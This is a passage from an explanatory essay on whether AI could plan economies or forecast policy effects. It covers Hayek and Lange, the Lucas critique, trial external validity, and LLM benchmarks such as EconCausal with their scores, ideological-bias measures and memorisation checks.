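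By 1967 there were electronic computers. In *The Computer and the Market*, Lange recalled that Hayek and the economist Lionel Robbins had thought planning impractical because nobody could solve thousands of simultaneous equations. He now replied, "so what's the trouble?" He argued that a computer would solve them in less than a second, whereas a market solves them slowly, through booms and slumps that make some people richer and others poorer. He conceded that some problems might be too big for any computer, and he thought planners would have to check their forecasts for consumer goods against what people bought.

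Lange understated the importance of that last concession. In his 1936 scheme, the Board learned from each round of firms' orders how much steel they wanted at the current price. A computer can't solve the equations unless someone has already supplied figures for how much of every product buyers would want at prices nobody has yet charged.

### Which obstacles more intelligence removes

A planner has to compute the answer, gather knowledge that is scattered and often unspoken, and get people to truthfully report what they know. Participants in the debate often treated these as one problem, but a more capable AI would help much more with some than with others.

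A capable AI would help most with computing. The foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay repeats a joke by the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko, that with the help of computers a fully balanced plan for next year would be ready in 30,000 years. That plan would have covered millions of products. A benefit reform is much simpler, and an ordinary computer can apply new rules to a whole country's tax records. The AI in the opening example made no computing mistakes.

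More intelligence makes some knowledge easier to gather. Companies now keep databases of idle machines and surplus stock, two of Hayek's examples, and a capable system can infer a lot from such records. But *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* (Martinelli, 2024) defines economic knowledge as also situated, meaning that it matters who holds it and in what context, and tacit, meaning that the holder may be unable to put it into words. The shop assistant may not know whether she will quit until she has seen her first payslip under the new rules. Until she decides, an AI can only estimate the odds.

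Getting people to tell the truth is mostly a problem of incentives, not intelligence. The Irish Times' *Three share Nobel prize* gives the example of a company that would make a profit selling a service for 150 dollars but claims it needs 200, and a buyer who would pay up to 170 but claims 100 is the limit. Both would gain from a deal at 160, but they may never reach one. The economist Leonid Hurwicz, who built a general theory of such situations after the exchanges between Lange and Hayek, called a rule incentive compatible if people serve their own interests by reporting honestly. According to VoxEU, a central insight of his work is that a planner who depends on people's information has to give them an incentive to reveal it.

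Under some auction rules, a firm does best to bid exactly what a licence is worth to it, whatever its rivals bid. If the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, a firm that values a licence at 170 should bid 170. If it bids 140 and a rival bids 150, it loses a licence it could have had for 150. If it bids 200 and the rival bids 190, it pays 190 for something worth 170.

However, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and seller each know only their own figure, either can walk away, and nobody can be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile, then no rule brings about every worthwhile deal unless an outsider puts in money. This remains true however intelligent the planner is. The way around it is to discover the private figures by other means, such as inspecting the company's books. Defenders of planning accept that the problem is real. In a 1993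 book quoted in P2P Foundation's *Problem with Technosocialism*, Cockshott and Cottrell wrote that a planned economy needs the right incentives for accurate reporting as well as the right hardware and software.

The shop assistant's 80 per cent rate comes from the same difficulty. The government wants to help people who can't earn much, but it can only see what people actually earn, so someone who could earn more can qualify by working less. If officials could see how much each person was able to earn, they could base taxes and benefits on that, and nobody would lose benefits by working an extra hour.

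### Does AI reopen the debate?

Some people now think Hayek's argument no longer holds. Feng Xiang, a legal scholar quoted in an essay from the University at Buffalo, claims that AI offers the first real alternative to market signals because it can manage complex systems through constant feedback. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig make a more careful case in a 2025 paper. A newspaper columnist quoted in Hot Air's *Could AI Undermine Hayek's Point About the Limits of Central Planning* (2026) reads it as showing that AI's ability to collect and store information overturns Hayek's conclusion. Brynjolfsson does not welcome the prospect and warns of extreme concentration of economic and political power.

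Others think AI changes little. The economist Acemoglu (2023) points out that Hayek was concerned with how an economy adapts to change, which requires people to create new information as well as use what exists. He thinks even an all-powerful LLM would lack that new information. *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem*, a preprint, argues that the claims for AI planning misunderstand what kind of knowledge these models have. The AI company Thinking Machines also sides with Hayek. In a Wall Street Journal passage that the blogger DBx (2026) reproduces, it wrote that central planning fails because productive knowledge is local, fleeting and privately held, and that a centralised intelligence would face the same challenge.

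The most sweeping version of this argument goes too far. Mises Wire claims that the data to feed the computers do not exist before people act. If that ruled out planning, it would also rule out ordering Saturday's bread on Thursday, which supermarkets do by forecasting their customers' choices, usually well. But supermarkets have prices to work with, and Mises anticipated the comparison with big companies. He wrote that their departments can keep separate accounts only because they value what they use at market prices.

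Hayek's argument also applies to some kinds of redistribution much more than others. A planner who sets the price of bread or runs a collective farm needs the detailed local knowledge Hayek described, but a government that pays cash does not, because recipients decide for themselves what to buy. The government needs to forecast totals, such as how many people in a hundred will stop work, and Hayek observed that totals are much steadier than the details behind them. So an AI could forecast the effects of a cash benefit well even if it would run a steel industry badly. But forecasts of totals have another weakness, which economists discovered in the 1970s.

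### The Lucas critique

For years, economists saw that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. They called this relationship the Phillips curve, and many thought governments could get more jobs by accepting more inflation. Gupta and Imas recount in *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships* that inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s, and that expansionary policy did not bring the jobs back.

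A simple version shows why. Let $\pi$ be inflation, $\pi^e$ the inflation people expect, and $u$ the unemployment rate, all in per cent, and suppose that

$$\pi = \pi^e - (u - 5)$$

While people expect 2 per cent inflation, a country's records might show inflation of 2 per cent when unemployment is 5 per cent, and 3 per cent when unemployment is 4 per cent. A government could conclude that accepting one more point of inflation will permanently lower unemployment by one point. It tries this, and it works in the first year. But workers then expect 3 per cent inflation and ask for higher wages, so keeping unemployment at 4 per cent takes 4 per cent inflation the next year and 5 per cent the year after. If the government instead holds inflation at 3 per cent, unemployment returns to 5 per cent. The pattern in the old data held only while people did not expect the policy.

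Robert Lucas generalised this in 1976. His argument, known as the Lucas critique, is that patterns in past data can stop holding when a policy changes, because people change their behaviour in response. His remedy was to model what people want and expect, and to work out from that how they would respond to a new rule.

Cash payments raise the same problem. Suppose a 30-year-old gets 1,000 dollars a month for three years, as people did in the Texas and Illinois trial. If she spreads the 36,000 dollars over the next 50 years, she has only 60 dollars more a month, whereas a permanent payment would give her the full 1,000. The permanent payment should therefore reduce her work by more. A one-off payment is even less useful to a planner trying to predict the effects of a permanent one. In practice, many people can't or don't try to spread money so evenly, so the true difference is smaller than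 these figures imply.

A temporary change in the withdrawal rate can cause the opposite error. If the shop assistant loses 80 cents of each dollar for only three years, she has a good reason to study or look after a child now and work more later. She wouldn't gain by waiting if the rate were permanent. A three-year trial of the whole guaranteed-income plan could therefore understate one response and overstate the other, and the employment figure alone wouldn't show which error was larger.

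Gupta and Imas ran a small test of whether a system trained on past data avoids this problem. They used a standard New Keynesian textbook model to simulate an economy's output, inflation and interest rates. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs, on the simulated data, then tested it on versions of the economy whose settings it had not seen in training. It followed the true path closely over 50 periods. When they added a sudden shock, such as a change in policy, it generally got the direction of the immediate effect right and the size roughly right. After that, its predictions swung back and forth too much and sometimes changed sign. Its average squared error was still about a tenth of that of a simple linear model of the kind Lucas had criticised.

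That comparison favored the transformer, because Gupta and Imas had given it the economy's settings and the shocks. After readers pointed this out, Gupta and Imas trained another transformer on only the economic outcomes, and it still beat a standard statistical method. They conclude that such models weaken the Lucas critique for modest policy changes but don't eliminate it.

*Economists are becoming scaling-pilled* is more optimistic, because in chess and language, general methods with more computing power eventually beat systems built on expert knowledge. But researchers can't rerun history under different policies, as they can with a simulated economy. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025) notes that quarterly economic series rarely contain more than a few hundred observations. Its solution is to generate millions of artificial histories from an economic theory and mix them with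 the real data. A forecasting model trained this way will probably reproduce the theory's errors.

An LLM differs from either because it learns from text, including Lucas's work. It can very likely explain why a permanent payment has different effects from a temporary one. But it may not use that explanation when it forecasts, since the models in the earlier studies often failed to apply what they could state. An examiner can check by asking for the effect of 1,000 dollars a month for three years and, separately, for life. If the AI gives the same figure both times without giving a reason, it is repeating the trial result.

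### When the place changes

Even an identical policy can have different effects somewhere else. External validity is whether a result found in one place, time or population holds in another. The Kenyan transfers, for instance, might have pushed up prices in a town whose businesses were already busy.

Eva Vivalt, who led the Texas and Illinois trial, had earlier tested how well study results for one kind of programme and one outcome predict what another study of the same programme and outcome will find. Her 2020 paper *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?* used about 15,000 estimates from 635 studies of 20 kinds of development programme, including cash transfers, microfinance and deworming. In the median case, the prediction had the right sign about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

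Effect sizes were even harder to predict. When Vivalt used the average of the other results as the forecast, the typical error was about two and a half times as large as the average effect. If a type of programme raises school attendance by 2 points on average, a forecast of 2 points for the next one would typically miss by about 5. Some of that error is chance, since many of the studies were small, but some of it is predictable. Programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by charities or academics, so an AI that has read mostly about well-run pilots should lower its forecast when a government takes over.

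### What experts achieve

Experts do best when the setting is simple and they know a lot about it. Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope tested this in their 2018 paper *Predicting Experimental Results*. Nearly 10,000 people recruited online were split into 18 groups, each with a different incentive, and spent ten minutes pressing two keys in turn. Some earned money for themselves, some earned it for a charity, and some only heard how well others had done. 208 academic experts saw the average scores for three of the groups and forecast the scores for the other 15.

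The experts' average forecast was good, with a correlation of 0.77 with the actual scores. On scores of around 2,000, it missed by fewer than 100 points, while the typical expert missed by about 170. It was more accurate than 96 per cent of the individual experts. Professors were no more accurate than junior academics, and frequently cited researchers were no more accurate than others. Non-experts did as well as experts when the task was only to rank the incentives from weakest to strongest.

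One of the experts' biggest mistakes was to underestimate a financial incentive, which is the mistake people usually expect from a naive AI. People worked much harder for a cent per thousand points than for no pay. Many experts had expected such a tiny payment to put people off by making the task feel like badly paid work.

Political events are much harder to predict. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on more than 27,000 forecasts that 284 experts made over about two decades. They typically had to predict whether something, such as a country's growth or its government's share of spending, would stay about the same, go up or go down. As a group, the experts did little better than if they had given each option an equal chance, and they did worse than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends. They were also overconfident. About 15 per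 cent of the events they called impossible happened, and roughly a quarter of those they called certain did not.

Tetlock later found people who do better. In a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011, his team recruited thousands of volunteers, identified the best and put them in groups. The team beat the official control group by 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second. Most of those questions resolved within about a year. The accuracy of Tetlock's earlier experts had fallen towards chance on questions three to five years ahead, and the child health programmes took much longer than that to produce returns.

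The economists who forecast the Texas and Illinois trial had mixed success, so policy experiments seem to fall somewhere between key-pressing and geopolitics in how predictable they are. Economists have also taken one of the AI tests described in the next section.

### A standard for the AI

A fair test would start by comparing forecasts with rules that require no understanding. The no-change baseline predicts that an outcome will stay at its last value, which for a treatment effect means predicting zero. Other rules predict the most common direction every time or repeat the average of past studies. Tetlock's experts show that these rules are harder to beat than they look.

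Three of the trials from the previous section show how the scoring works. Employment fell by 4.1 points in the Texas and Illinois trial, but rose by about 2.5 points with the New York wage top-up and about 1 point in Atlanta.

| Forecaster | Texas and Illinois | New York | Atlanta | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 points |
| "Benefits cut employment by 4 points" | −4 | −4 | −4 | 3.9 points |
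| Separates cash from wage top-ups | −3 | +2 | +2 | 0.9 points |

The forecaster in the second row is almost exactly right about the most famous trial but does worse overall than someone who forecasts no effect every time. The forecaster in the third row gets no trial exactly right, but knows that it matters whether people have to work to get the money. A real test would need many more cases, with results the AI couldn't have read beforehand.

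The AI should then answer the same questions as human experts, with the same background information. DellaVigna and Pope gave their experts three known results to start from, so an AI that gets none would have a harder task. The AI should be compared separately with individual experts and with their average forecast, since matching a typical expert is much easier than matching the average of 200. The AI should also give probabilities, so that an examiner can tell a cautious forecast from a confident mistake.

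An AI that can't beat the simple rules hasn't shown that it can predict a policy's effects, however well it explains the theory. If it beats them and does as well as a typical economist, it has passed the test we would set a person. If it then misjudges the effect of a new benefit by two points, that error should make us doubt its understanding of incentives no more than it would make us doubt the economist's.

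## Testing whether an AI predicts the direction of a policy's effect

Predicting whether a policy will raise employment, lower it or leave it unchanged is simpler than predicting how many shop assistants will stop work. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether LLMs can predict the direction of an effect. It tests 19 models on questions drawn from more than thirty years of published economics.

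### How EconCausal works

The team started with 5,006 papers that the National Bureau of Economic Research circulated between 1991 and 2025 and that later appeared in a leading economics or finance journal. An LLM read each paper three times and listed its causal claims, and the team kept those that appeared in at least two readings. They dropped papers that contained only theory. An LLM also summarised each study's place, period and population in at most 100 words. Three other LLMs then graded every claim against the original paper, and the team removed the 27.3 per cent that failed, leaving 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers.

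Each finding has a treatment (the policy or event), an outcome, a setting and one of four answers: the treatment raised the outcome, lowered it, had no statistically significant effect on it, or had mixed effects, for example because it helped one group and hurt another. An effect is statistically significant if chance alone would seldom produce one as large.

Three economics professors, two of them authors of the paper, checked a sample and approved 86.6 per cent of the findings in it that had survived the grading. So about 13 per cent of the surviving findings may have some defect, though the professors rarely objected to the direction of the effect.

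The models do three tasks. In the first, a model reads a setting, a treatment and an outcome, and picks one of the four answers. In the second, it also reads what a related study found somewhere else. For example, it reads that higher subsidies led more people to take out insurance in an experiment in Jiangxi, China, and has to predict the effect of higher subsidies on an insurance exchange in Massachusetts. The third task is the same as the second, except that the researchers falsify the related finding. The model reads that higher subsidies in Jiangxi led fewer people to take out insurance, and isn't told that this is false.

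### A minimum wage rise, worked through

In one sample question, the model has to predict how raising the minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour during a regional recession affects employment. Those are the figures for New Jersey in April 1992, a case that the economists David Card and Alan Krueger made famous.

The textbook prediction is that a higher minimum wage in New Jersey would reduce employment at fast-food restaurants, because workers would become more expensive. But where employers have the power to hold wages down, a higher minimum can raise employment. Since theory is consistent with both outcomes, the model needs information about these restaurants to predict the direction of the effect.

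Card and Krueger compared restaurants in New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage, with restaurants across the border in eastern Pennsylvania, where the minimum wage stayed the same. With two half-time workers counted as one full-time worker, the average New Jersey restaurant went from 20.44 workers to 21.03, a gain of 0.59. The average Pennsylvania restaurant went from 23.33 to 21.17, a loss of 2.16. If New Jersey would otherwise have followed Pennsylvania, the higher minimum wage added about 2.75 workers per restaurant.

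A model that knows only the textbook rule would answer "lowered" and be marked wrong. But the answer is hard to mark. According to the working paper, employment had risen by 13 per cent relative to Pennsylvania, while the summary of the published version mentions only that there was no sign of a fall. One reader might record the result as "raised" and another as "no significant effect". David Neumark and William Wascher later examined payroll records from the same two states and concluded that the minimum-wage rise had reduced fast-food employment by about 4 per cent, so the correct answer to a question based on their paper would be "lowered".

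The benchmark therefore measures whether a model can predict what a particular study reported. The study's finding is usually a good guide to what the policy did, but researchers sometimes still dispute the effect, and a model can then be marked wrong for giving the other side's answer.

### Scores in a single setting

On the first task, Gemini 3 Flash got 83.9 per cent of the economics questions right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 83.1 per cent of the finance questions right. The 19 models averaged 69.0 per cent in economics and 67.5 per cent in finance. Gemini 3 Flash was one of the three LLMs that graded the findings, which may have raised its score slightly.

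These scores look less impressive given that a forecaster who knew no economics could get about 57 per cent by answering "raised" nearly every time, because most of the published effects are increases. That estimate comes from the smallest model in the test, Llama 3.2 1B, which got 57.0 per cent in economics. Its score on a second measure, which gives the four answers equal weight, is almost exactly what a model would get by answering that way. The average model beats 57 per cent by 12 points and the best one by 27.

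Lee and colleagues also checked how much the models use the description of the setting. On 273 questions, the models scored an average of 68.0 per cent when given only the treatment and the outcome, and 73.6 per cent when given the setting as well. They could evidently answer most questions without being told the country or decade. A higher subsidy for insurance will lead more people to buy it almost anywhere, so this isn't necessarily a fault. But a high score on the first task is then mostly evidence that a model can predict the usual direction of an effect. The guaranteed income is harder because the direction of its effect on employment depends on which benefits a country had before.

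### When two places disagree

The second task is closer to that case. It has 415 pairs of studies. In 124 pairs, the two studies reached different answers, and in 50 of those, one found an increase and the other a decrease.

| | 291 pairs where the studies agree | 124 pairs where they differ | All 415 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average model, without the related study | 83.3% | 55.8% | 75.1% |
| Average model, shown the related study | 87.7% | 44.3% | 74.8% |
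| Copying the related study's answer | 100% | 0% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, shown the related study | 94.8% | 80.6% | 90.6% |

The average model scored fewer than five points higher than it would have by always copying the related study's answer. On pairs of studies with different answers, it was right only 44.27 per cent of the time, and most of its errors repeated the related study's answer.

The low figure partly reflects how the researchers chose the pairs. In these pairs the related study pointed the wrong way, so anyone who takes evidence seriously will do worse on them. Across all the pairs, the two studies agree 70 per cent of the time, so a sensible forecaster would give the related study some weight and should gain more on the pairs that agree than it loses on the rest. But after seeing the related study, the average model got about 13 more answers right on the 291 agreeing pairs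 and about 14 fewer right on the other 124, so on average the models did not benefit from it.

To test whether extra reading distracts a model, the team replaced the related study with an unrelated finding. This reduced accuracy by about four points on both kinds of pair. The related study raised accuracy on one kind and lowered it on the other, so the models were clearly using it, but they were poor at judging when it applied.

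A planner who made this mistake would see that the Kenyan transfers hardly reduced work and wrongly expect the same of the payments in Texas and Illinois.

Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly avoided copying and got 80.6 per cent of the differing pairs right. Its overall score implies that it also got about 95 per cent of the agreeing pairs right, so it seems to have lost little there. No other model came close on the differing pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.1 per cent, Gemini 3 Flash 62.1 and GPT-5.2 47.6. The weakest, Qwen3 8B, scored 13.7 per cent because it copied nearly everything. Because the scores vary so widely, the 44 per cent average is a poor guide to what LLMs as a class can do, and one strong model is enough to show that the task is possible. It is less certain how Gemini 3.1 Pro did it, because its training data may have included many of the studies.

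False findings misled most models too. In the third task, the commercial models scored an average of 63.7 per cent and the open ones (those anyone can download and run) 50.1, though Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.7. A careful person would also make some of these errors, having no reason to suspect that a reported result is made up. More thinking time didn't reliably help. When Lee and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of several models from low to high, or switched reasoning on, accuracy with false findings fell by an average of 9.7 points.

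### Expecting an effect where there was none

The models did worst on findings of no significant effect. They recognised 19.16 per cent of these findings, averaged over the three tasks with economics and finance counted separately in the first. Picking one of the four answers at random would get 25 per cent of them right. The models recognised 77.6 per cent of the increases and 64.0 per cent of the decreases.

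Some of this difficulty comes from how the question is set up. Paycheck Plus, a wage top-up, was tested in New York and Atlanta. EconCausal would record the New York result as an increase and the Atlanta result as no effect, because Atlanta's rise of about one point could have been chance. If the Atlanta trial had been much larger, the same rise would count as an increase. So to answer correctly, a model has to guess how precise a study was as well as what the policy did, and the summaries of the settings often don't help with that.

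But the habit of expecting an effect also matters outside the test. Many government policies change very little, and an adviser that almost never predicts "no difference" will oversell some and raise false alarms about others. The habit may come from the models' training data, since studies that find no effect are harder to publish. The models also seem prone to answering without enough information. When the team removed the settings and allowed GPT-4o to answer "unknown", it did so for only 6.8 per cent of the economics questions and 9.4 per cent of the finance questions. The team didn't repeat this check on newer models.

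### Three economists take the test

The same three economists who had checked the findings answered ten questions on each task.

| Task | Economists | Commercial models | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single setting, economics | 35.6% | 55.8% | 47.9% |
| Single setting, finance | 70.0% | 91.7% | 85.5% |
| With a related study | 70.0% | 68.9% | 61.0% |
| With a related study that differs | 47.2% | 36.3% | 22.6% |
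| With a false finding | 23.3% | 50.3% | 39.0% |

The models' figures are their averages on the questions the economists answered. The economists did better than the models when the two studies differed, which is where a policy adviser most needs skill, but much worse when the related finding was false.

Thirty answers per task are too few to rank economists against models, and the economists also answered questions outside their specialisms, where they were less likely to have read the relevant paper. The comparison does suggest that the questions are hard. If economics professors get fewer than half of the differing pairs right, a model's 44 per cent is weak evidence that it lacks something an economist has. The average commercial model roughly matches a typical expert, though the expert score is an average of three people.

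### Do the mistakes favour one side?

An AI biased in favour of redistribution might overlook its costs, and so mispredict the effects of policies that fell short of their supporters' hopes more often than those of policies that met them. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in the EconCausal findings.

They used four LLMs to predict which answer to each question would be expected by people who favour government action to correct markets and reduce inequality, and which by people who favour markets and limited government. The two groups would expect different answers to 1,056 of the 10,490 questions. Minimum wages are a typical example, since supporters of markets expect them to reduce employment and supporters of intervention do not. The published answer matched one side's expectation in 878 of these questions, the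 intervention side's in 507 and the market side's in 371.

The team used two measures. The accuracy gap is a model's accuracy when the intervention side was right, minus its accuracy when the market side was right:

$$\Delta_{\text{acc}} = \text{Acc}_{\text{intervention}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{market}}$$

The directional error score looks only at the model's mistakes. It counts the wrong answers that the intervention side would have given, subtracts the wrong answers that the market side would have given, and expresses the difference as a percentage of all mistakes:

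$$B_{\text{dir}} = 100 \times \frac{\text{Errors}_{\text{intervention}} - \text{Errors}_{\text{market}}}{\text{Errors}_{\text{total}}}$$

Suppose a test has 100 contested questions, and the intervention side was right on 60 of them. A model gets 45 of those 60 right (75 per cent) and 24 of the other 40 (60 per cent), so its accuracy gap is 15 points. Of its 31 mistakes, 12 matched the intervention side's answer, 10 matched the market side's, and 9 matched neither. Its directional error score is 100 × (12 − 10) / 31, or about 6.

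Of the 20 models in the real test, 17 were more accurate when the intervention side was right. On average they scored 70.3 per cent on those questions and 59.8 per cent on the others, a gap of 10.5 points. The gap was 20.2 points in healthcare, 14.7 in welfare and redistribution, and 1.0 in trade. The results for each field rest on few questions, with 92 in welfare and redistribution and 38 in trade. The team also tried five rewordings of the instructions on 16 of the models, and the average gap remained each time.

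So if a minister uses an LLM of this generation to predict what a new benefit will do, the prediction is more likely to be wrong when the actual effect would disappoint the benefit's supporters. This pattern doesn't yet show that the models are biased.

### What could explain the gap

The intervention side was right in 57.7 per cent of the contested cases. A forecaster with no political views could learn that from the journals and lean towards the intervention side's answer when unsure. Suppose a forecaster taking the invented test knows only that the intervention side is right 60 per cent of the time. It guesses at random on each question, with a 60 per cent chance of giving the intervention side's answer. On average it gets 36 of the 60 intervention questions right, or 60 per cent, and 16 of the 40 market questions, or 40 per cent. Random guessing at this rate therefore produces an accuracy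 gap of 20 points, which is larger than the gap in the first example.

The directional error score correctly gives this forecaster zero, because the forecaster wrongly gives the market side's answer 24 times and the intervention side's answer 24 times. The real models look much less slanted on this measure, with commercial models averaging +2.3 and open models +7.3. A typical model made about 300 mistakes, of which only about a dozen more leaned towards intervention than towards markets. When models gave an answer that one of the two sides expected, it was the intervention side's 59.5 per cent of the time, very close to the true share of 57.7 per cent.

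To test other explanations for the gap, Lee and colleagues matched 352 questions on each side by subject and difficulty, and the gap shrank only to 9.5 points. Harder questions on the market side therefore don't explain the remaining gap, provided GPT-5 mini rated difficulty accurately. But a model that learned from its training text to expect intervention to work would still lean that way on matched questions. The models' general preference for answering "raised" could also produce a gap, but controlling for the direction of the true answer weakened the result by only about a tenth.

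The labels are another weak point. LLMs labelled what each side would expect after being given the paper's title but not its result, and a title can reveal the result. If the title points to a famous study of a policy that worked, a model might label that success as what supporters of intervention expected. Famous successes would then be concentrated on the intervention side, where they could raise accuracy because the tested models predict famous findings more easily. Two economists reviewed 126 of the labels, and one accepted 93.6 per cent and the other 98.4 per cent, which is reassuring. But they judged whether an existing label seemed valid, and agreeing with a label is easier than choosing one from scratch.

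Published research may not be a fair sample of policies, because researchers choose which policies to study and journals choose which results to print. If those choices favour interventions that worked, a model that has learned the literature perfectly will overestimate how well the next intervention will work. This test can't detect this error because its answer key comes from the same journals.

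Three of the newest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, were slightly more accurate when the market side was right, by 0.9, 3.3 and 0.4 points respectively. With this number of questions, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about six points in either direction, so none of the three has a clear gap. GPT-5.2, which is about as recent, still has a gap of 10.2 points. Opus 4.6's mistakes lean towards the market side, with a directional error score of −10.2. An adviser with that tendency would be more likely to exaggerate how much a benefit discourages work than to overlook it.

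Some of the gap appears early in training. An LLM first learns to predict text, which produces a base model, and developers then train it further to follow instructions. Lee and colleagues compared the two stages for two Qwen 3 models. The base models already had gaps of 9.9 and 11.5 points. After further training, both answered more contested questions correctly, but the gaps grew to 20.3 and 16.4 points. The directional error scores, which had been near zero, rose to 16.9 and 9.6. The further training evidently added a real slant to these two models, beyond whatever they had picked up from the text they were first trained on. Both are small models from one company, and the results for Claude and Gemini suggest that other companies' training has a different effect.

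### What the models would sacrifice for equality

A model can also favour redistribution because it gives equality more weight than other goals, even if its forecasts are accurate. Chupilkin (2025), in *Left Leaning Models*, measured this weighting by giving the model the forecasts. He told GPT-4o mini that it was, for example, a finance minister deciding on a tax reform, and listed the reform's expected effects on growth, unemployment, inflation, inequality, the environment, public debt and the stability of banks. The model rated the reform from 0 to 100. Each of the seven outcomes had two possible forecasts, which makes 128 combinations. He tested every combination for five kinds of policy, a total of 640 scenarios, and ran each scenario 100 times.

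Higher unemployment lowered the rating by 15.9 points, more pollution by 14.5, higher inequality by 14.3 and a greater risk of trouble at banks by 12.7. Higher public debt lowered it by 9.0 points and higher inflation by 7.1. Faster growth raised it by only 2.9. Four other models rated one of the five policies, a fiscal stimulus, and unemployment had the largest effect on each model's ratings.

Chupilkin concludes that the models lean left. The most striking result is the low weight they give to growth, but his scenarios partly explain it. Inequality either rose or fell by two points on the Gini scale, a standard measure of inequality, while growth rose in every scenario, by either 0.5 or 2 percentage points. A model that cared equally about both could easily react more to inequality, because only inequality ever got worse. All five models also date from 2024 or early 2025.

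In the tax scenario, GPT-4o mini rated a reform 16.1 points lower if it raised unemployment and 14.0 points lower if it raised inequality. It would therefore rate a reform that reduced inequality but raised unemployment about two points below one that did the reverse. These results don't support the idea that such a model would push for equality regardless of other effects. A model that weighed outcomes this way might recommend or reject the guaranteed income depending on what it expected the shop assistant to do, and that forecast would matter more than its politics.

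### Memory or reasoning

All these tests use published results, which may be in the models' training data. A model that has memorized Card and Krueger's paper can answer correctly without reasoning about restaurants. There are no published results to memorize for a policy that no government has tried, so a good score on these tests may not mean that a model can predict such a policy's effect.

LLMs can remember economic facts. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes work in which Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu asked a model for past economic and financial figures, and it often gave the exact values. It still did so when told to ignore anything after a certain date, so a tester can't rely on such an instruction to prevent recall.

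Lee and colleagues ran two checks. In the first, they showed each model the questions from 68 papers, without the answers, and asked it to name the paper, an author and the journal. In the second, they repeated the related-study task with 101 new pairs, in which the study to predict was published after August 2025.

| Model | Right on differing pairs | Named the paper, author and journal | Right on all original pairs | Right on newer pairs |
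|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 77.9% | 90.6% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.1% | 26.5% | 79.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.1% | 58.8% | 86.3% | 79.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.3% | 22.1% | 80.2% | 71.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.1% | 47.1% | 77.6% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6% | 7.4% | 76.9% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.7% | 0% | 72.0% | 80.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro identified more than three-quarters of the papers from a short description. The five models that did best on the differing pairs are also the five that recognised the most papers. We would expect this if they were remembering the answers, but also if more capable models both remember more and reason better.

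A better test compares each model's accuracy on the papers it recognised with its accuracy on those it didn't. No model was reliably more accurate on the papers it recognised. This is weak evidence that the models weren't relying on memory, because Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to recognise only 15 of the 68 papers, too few to compare, and a model may remember what a study found without remembering who wrote it.

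The results on the newer pairs leave open the possibility that Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on the original pairs that differ owed a good deal to memory. The average across all 19 models fell by only 2.6 points on the newer pairs, and Opus 4.6 improved, but so did Qwen3 8B, the model that copies, from 72.0 to 80.2 per cent. On the original pairs, Qwen3 8B was right about 97 per cent of the time when the two studies agreed and 14 per cent when they didn't. If it behaved the same way on the newer pairs, the studies must have agreed in about 80 per cent of them, compared with 70 per cent of the originals. Copying would then score about 80, hardly any worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro's 82.2, whereas Gemini beat copying by 20 points on the original pairs. This is a rough inference from one model's behaviour on 101 pairs, and chance alone could shift a score by seven or eight points. The team could settle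 much of this by publishing each model's score on the newer pairs that differ.

The models' written reasons don't settle it either. In one printed example, the researchers told GPT-5.2 that another study had found that higher government spending reduced output in the United States, when it had actually found an increase. GPT-5.2 correctly predicted an increase in the study it was asked about, but it also gave a plausible-sounding economic explanation for the false finding, pointing to the monetary policy the other study had assumed.

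The most reliable way to rule out memory is to ask about results that don't exist yet. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does this with economic statistics, collecting each forecast before the official figure comes out. Policy experiments take years, so testers usually settle for results released after a model's training data ends, though these may have leaked earlier. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, searched talks, abstracts and authors' web pages for earlier traces of the results, and asked the models whether they recalled any. The models reported recalling none from the 39 papers she kept as candidates, but they did recall some from papers she had already excluded, so asking can reveal some leaks.

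Her study also includes much newer models than either EconCausal test, whose latest models date from the first months of 2026. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 both did better than a forecast of no effect when predicting results they were very unlikely to have seen. This makes it hard to argue that LLMs only repeat findings they have read. But she scored the size of the effect, not its direction, so there is still no comparable score for predicting direction for models released since the middle of 2026.

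*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* offers a statistical check for testers who have only old results. The tester first asks the model to recall whether each outcome went up or down, and estimates how likely it is to remember each one. If the model's forecasts are much better for the outcomes it is more likely to remember, some of its apparent skill is memory.

A tester can also invent a case in which two countries adopt the guaranteed income and differ only in the benefits they had before. The first had none, and in the second, claimants lost a unit of benefit for every unit they earned. Because the countries are invented, the model can't repeat the findings of a study of them. It should predict that employment will fall in the first country, and it should at least mention the possibility of a rise in the second, where working now pays better than it did. This tests whether the model's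 forecast changes when the incentives do, but it can't show that the model is right about real people, because the expected answers come from theory.

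## Testing whether an AI predicts how people respond

To budget for the guaranteed income, a minister needs to know how much it will reduce employment. Researchers have tested whether LLMs can predict the size of people's responses as well as the direction. The first tests had LLMs predict survey answers, and more recent ones have had them predict what people spend and earn.

### Seventy survey experiments

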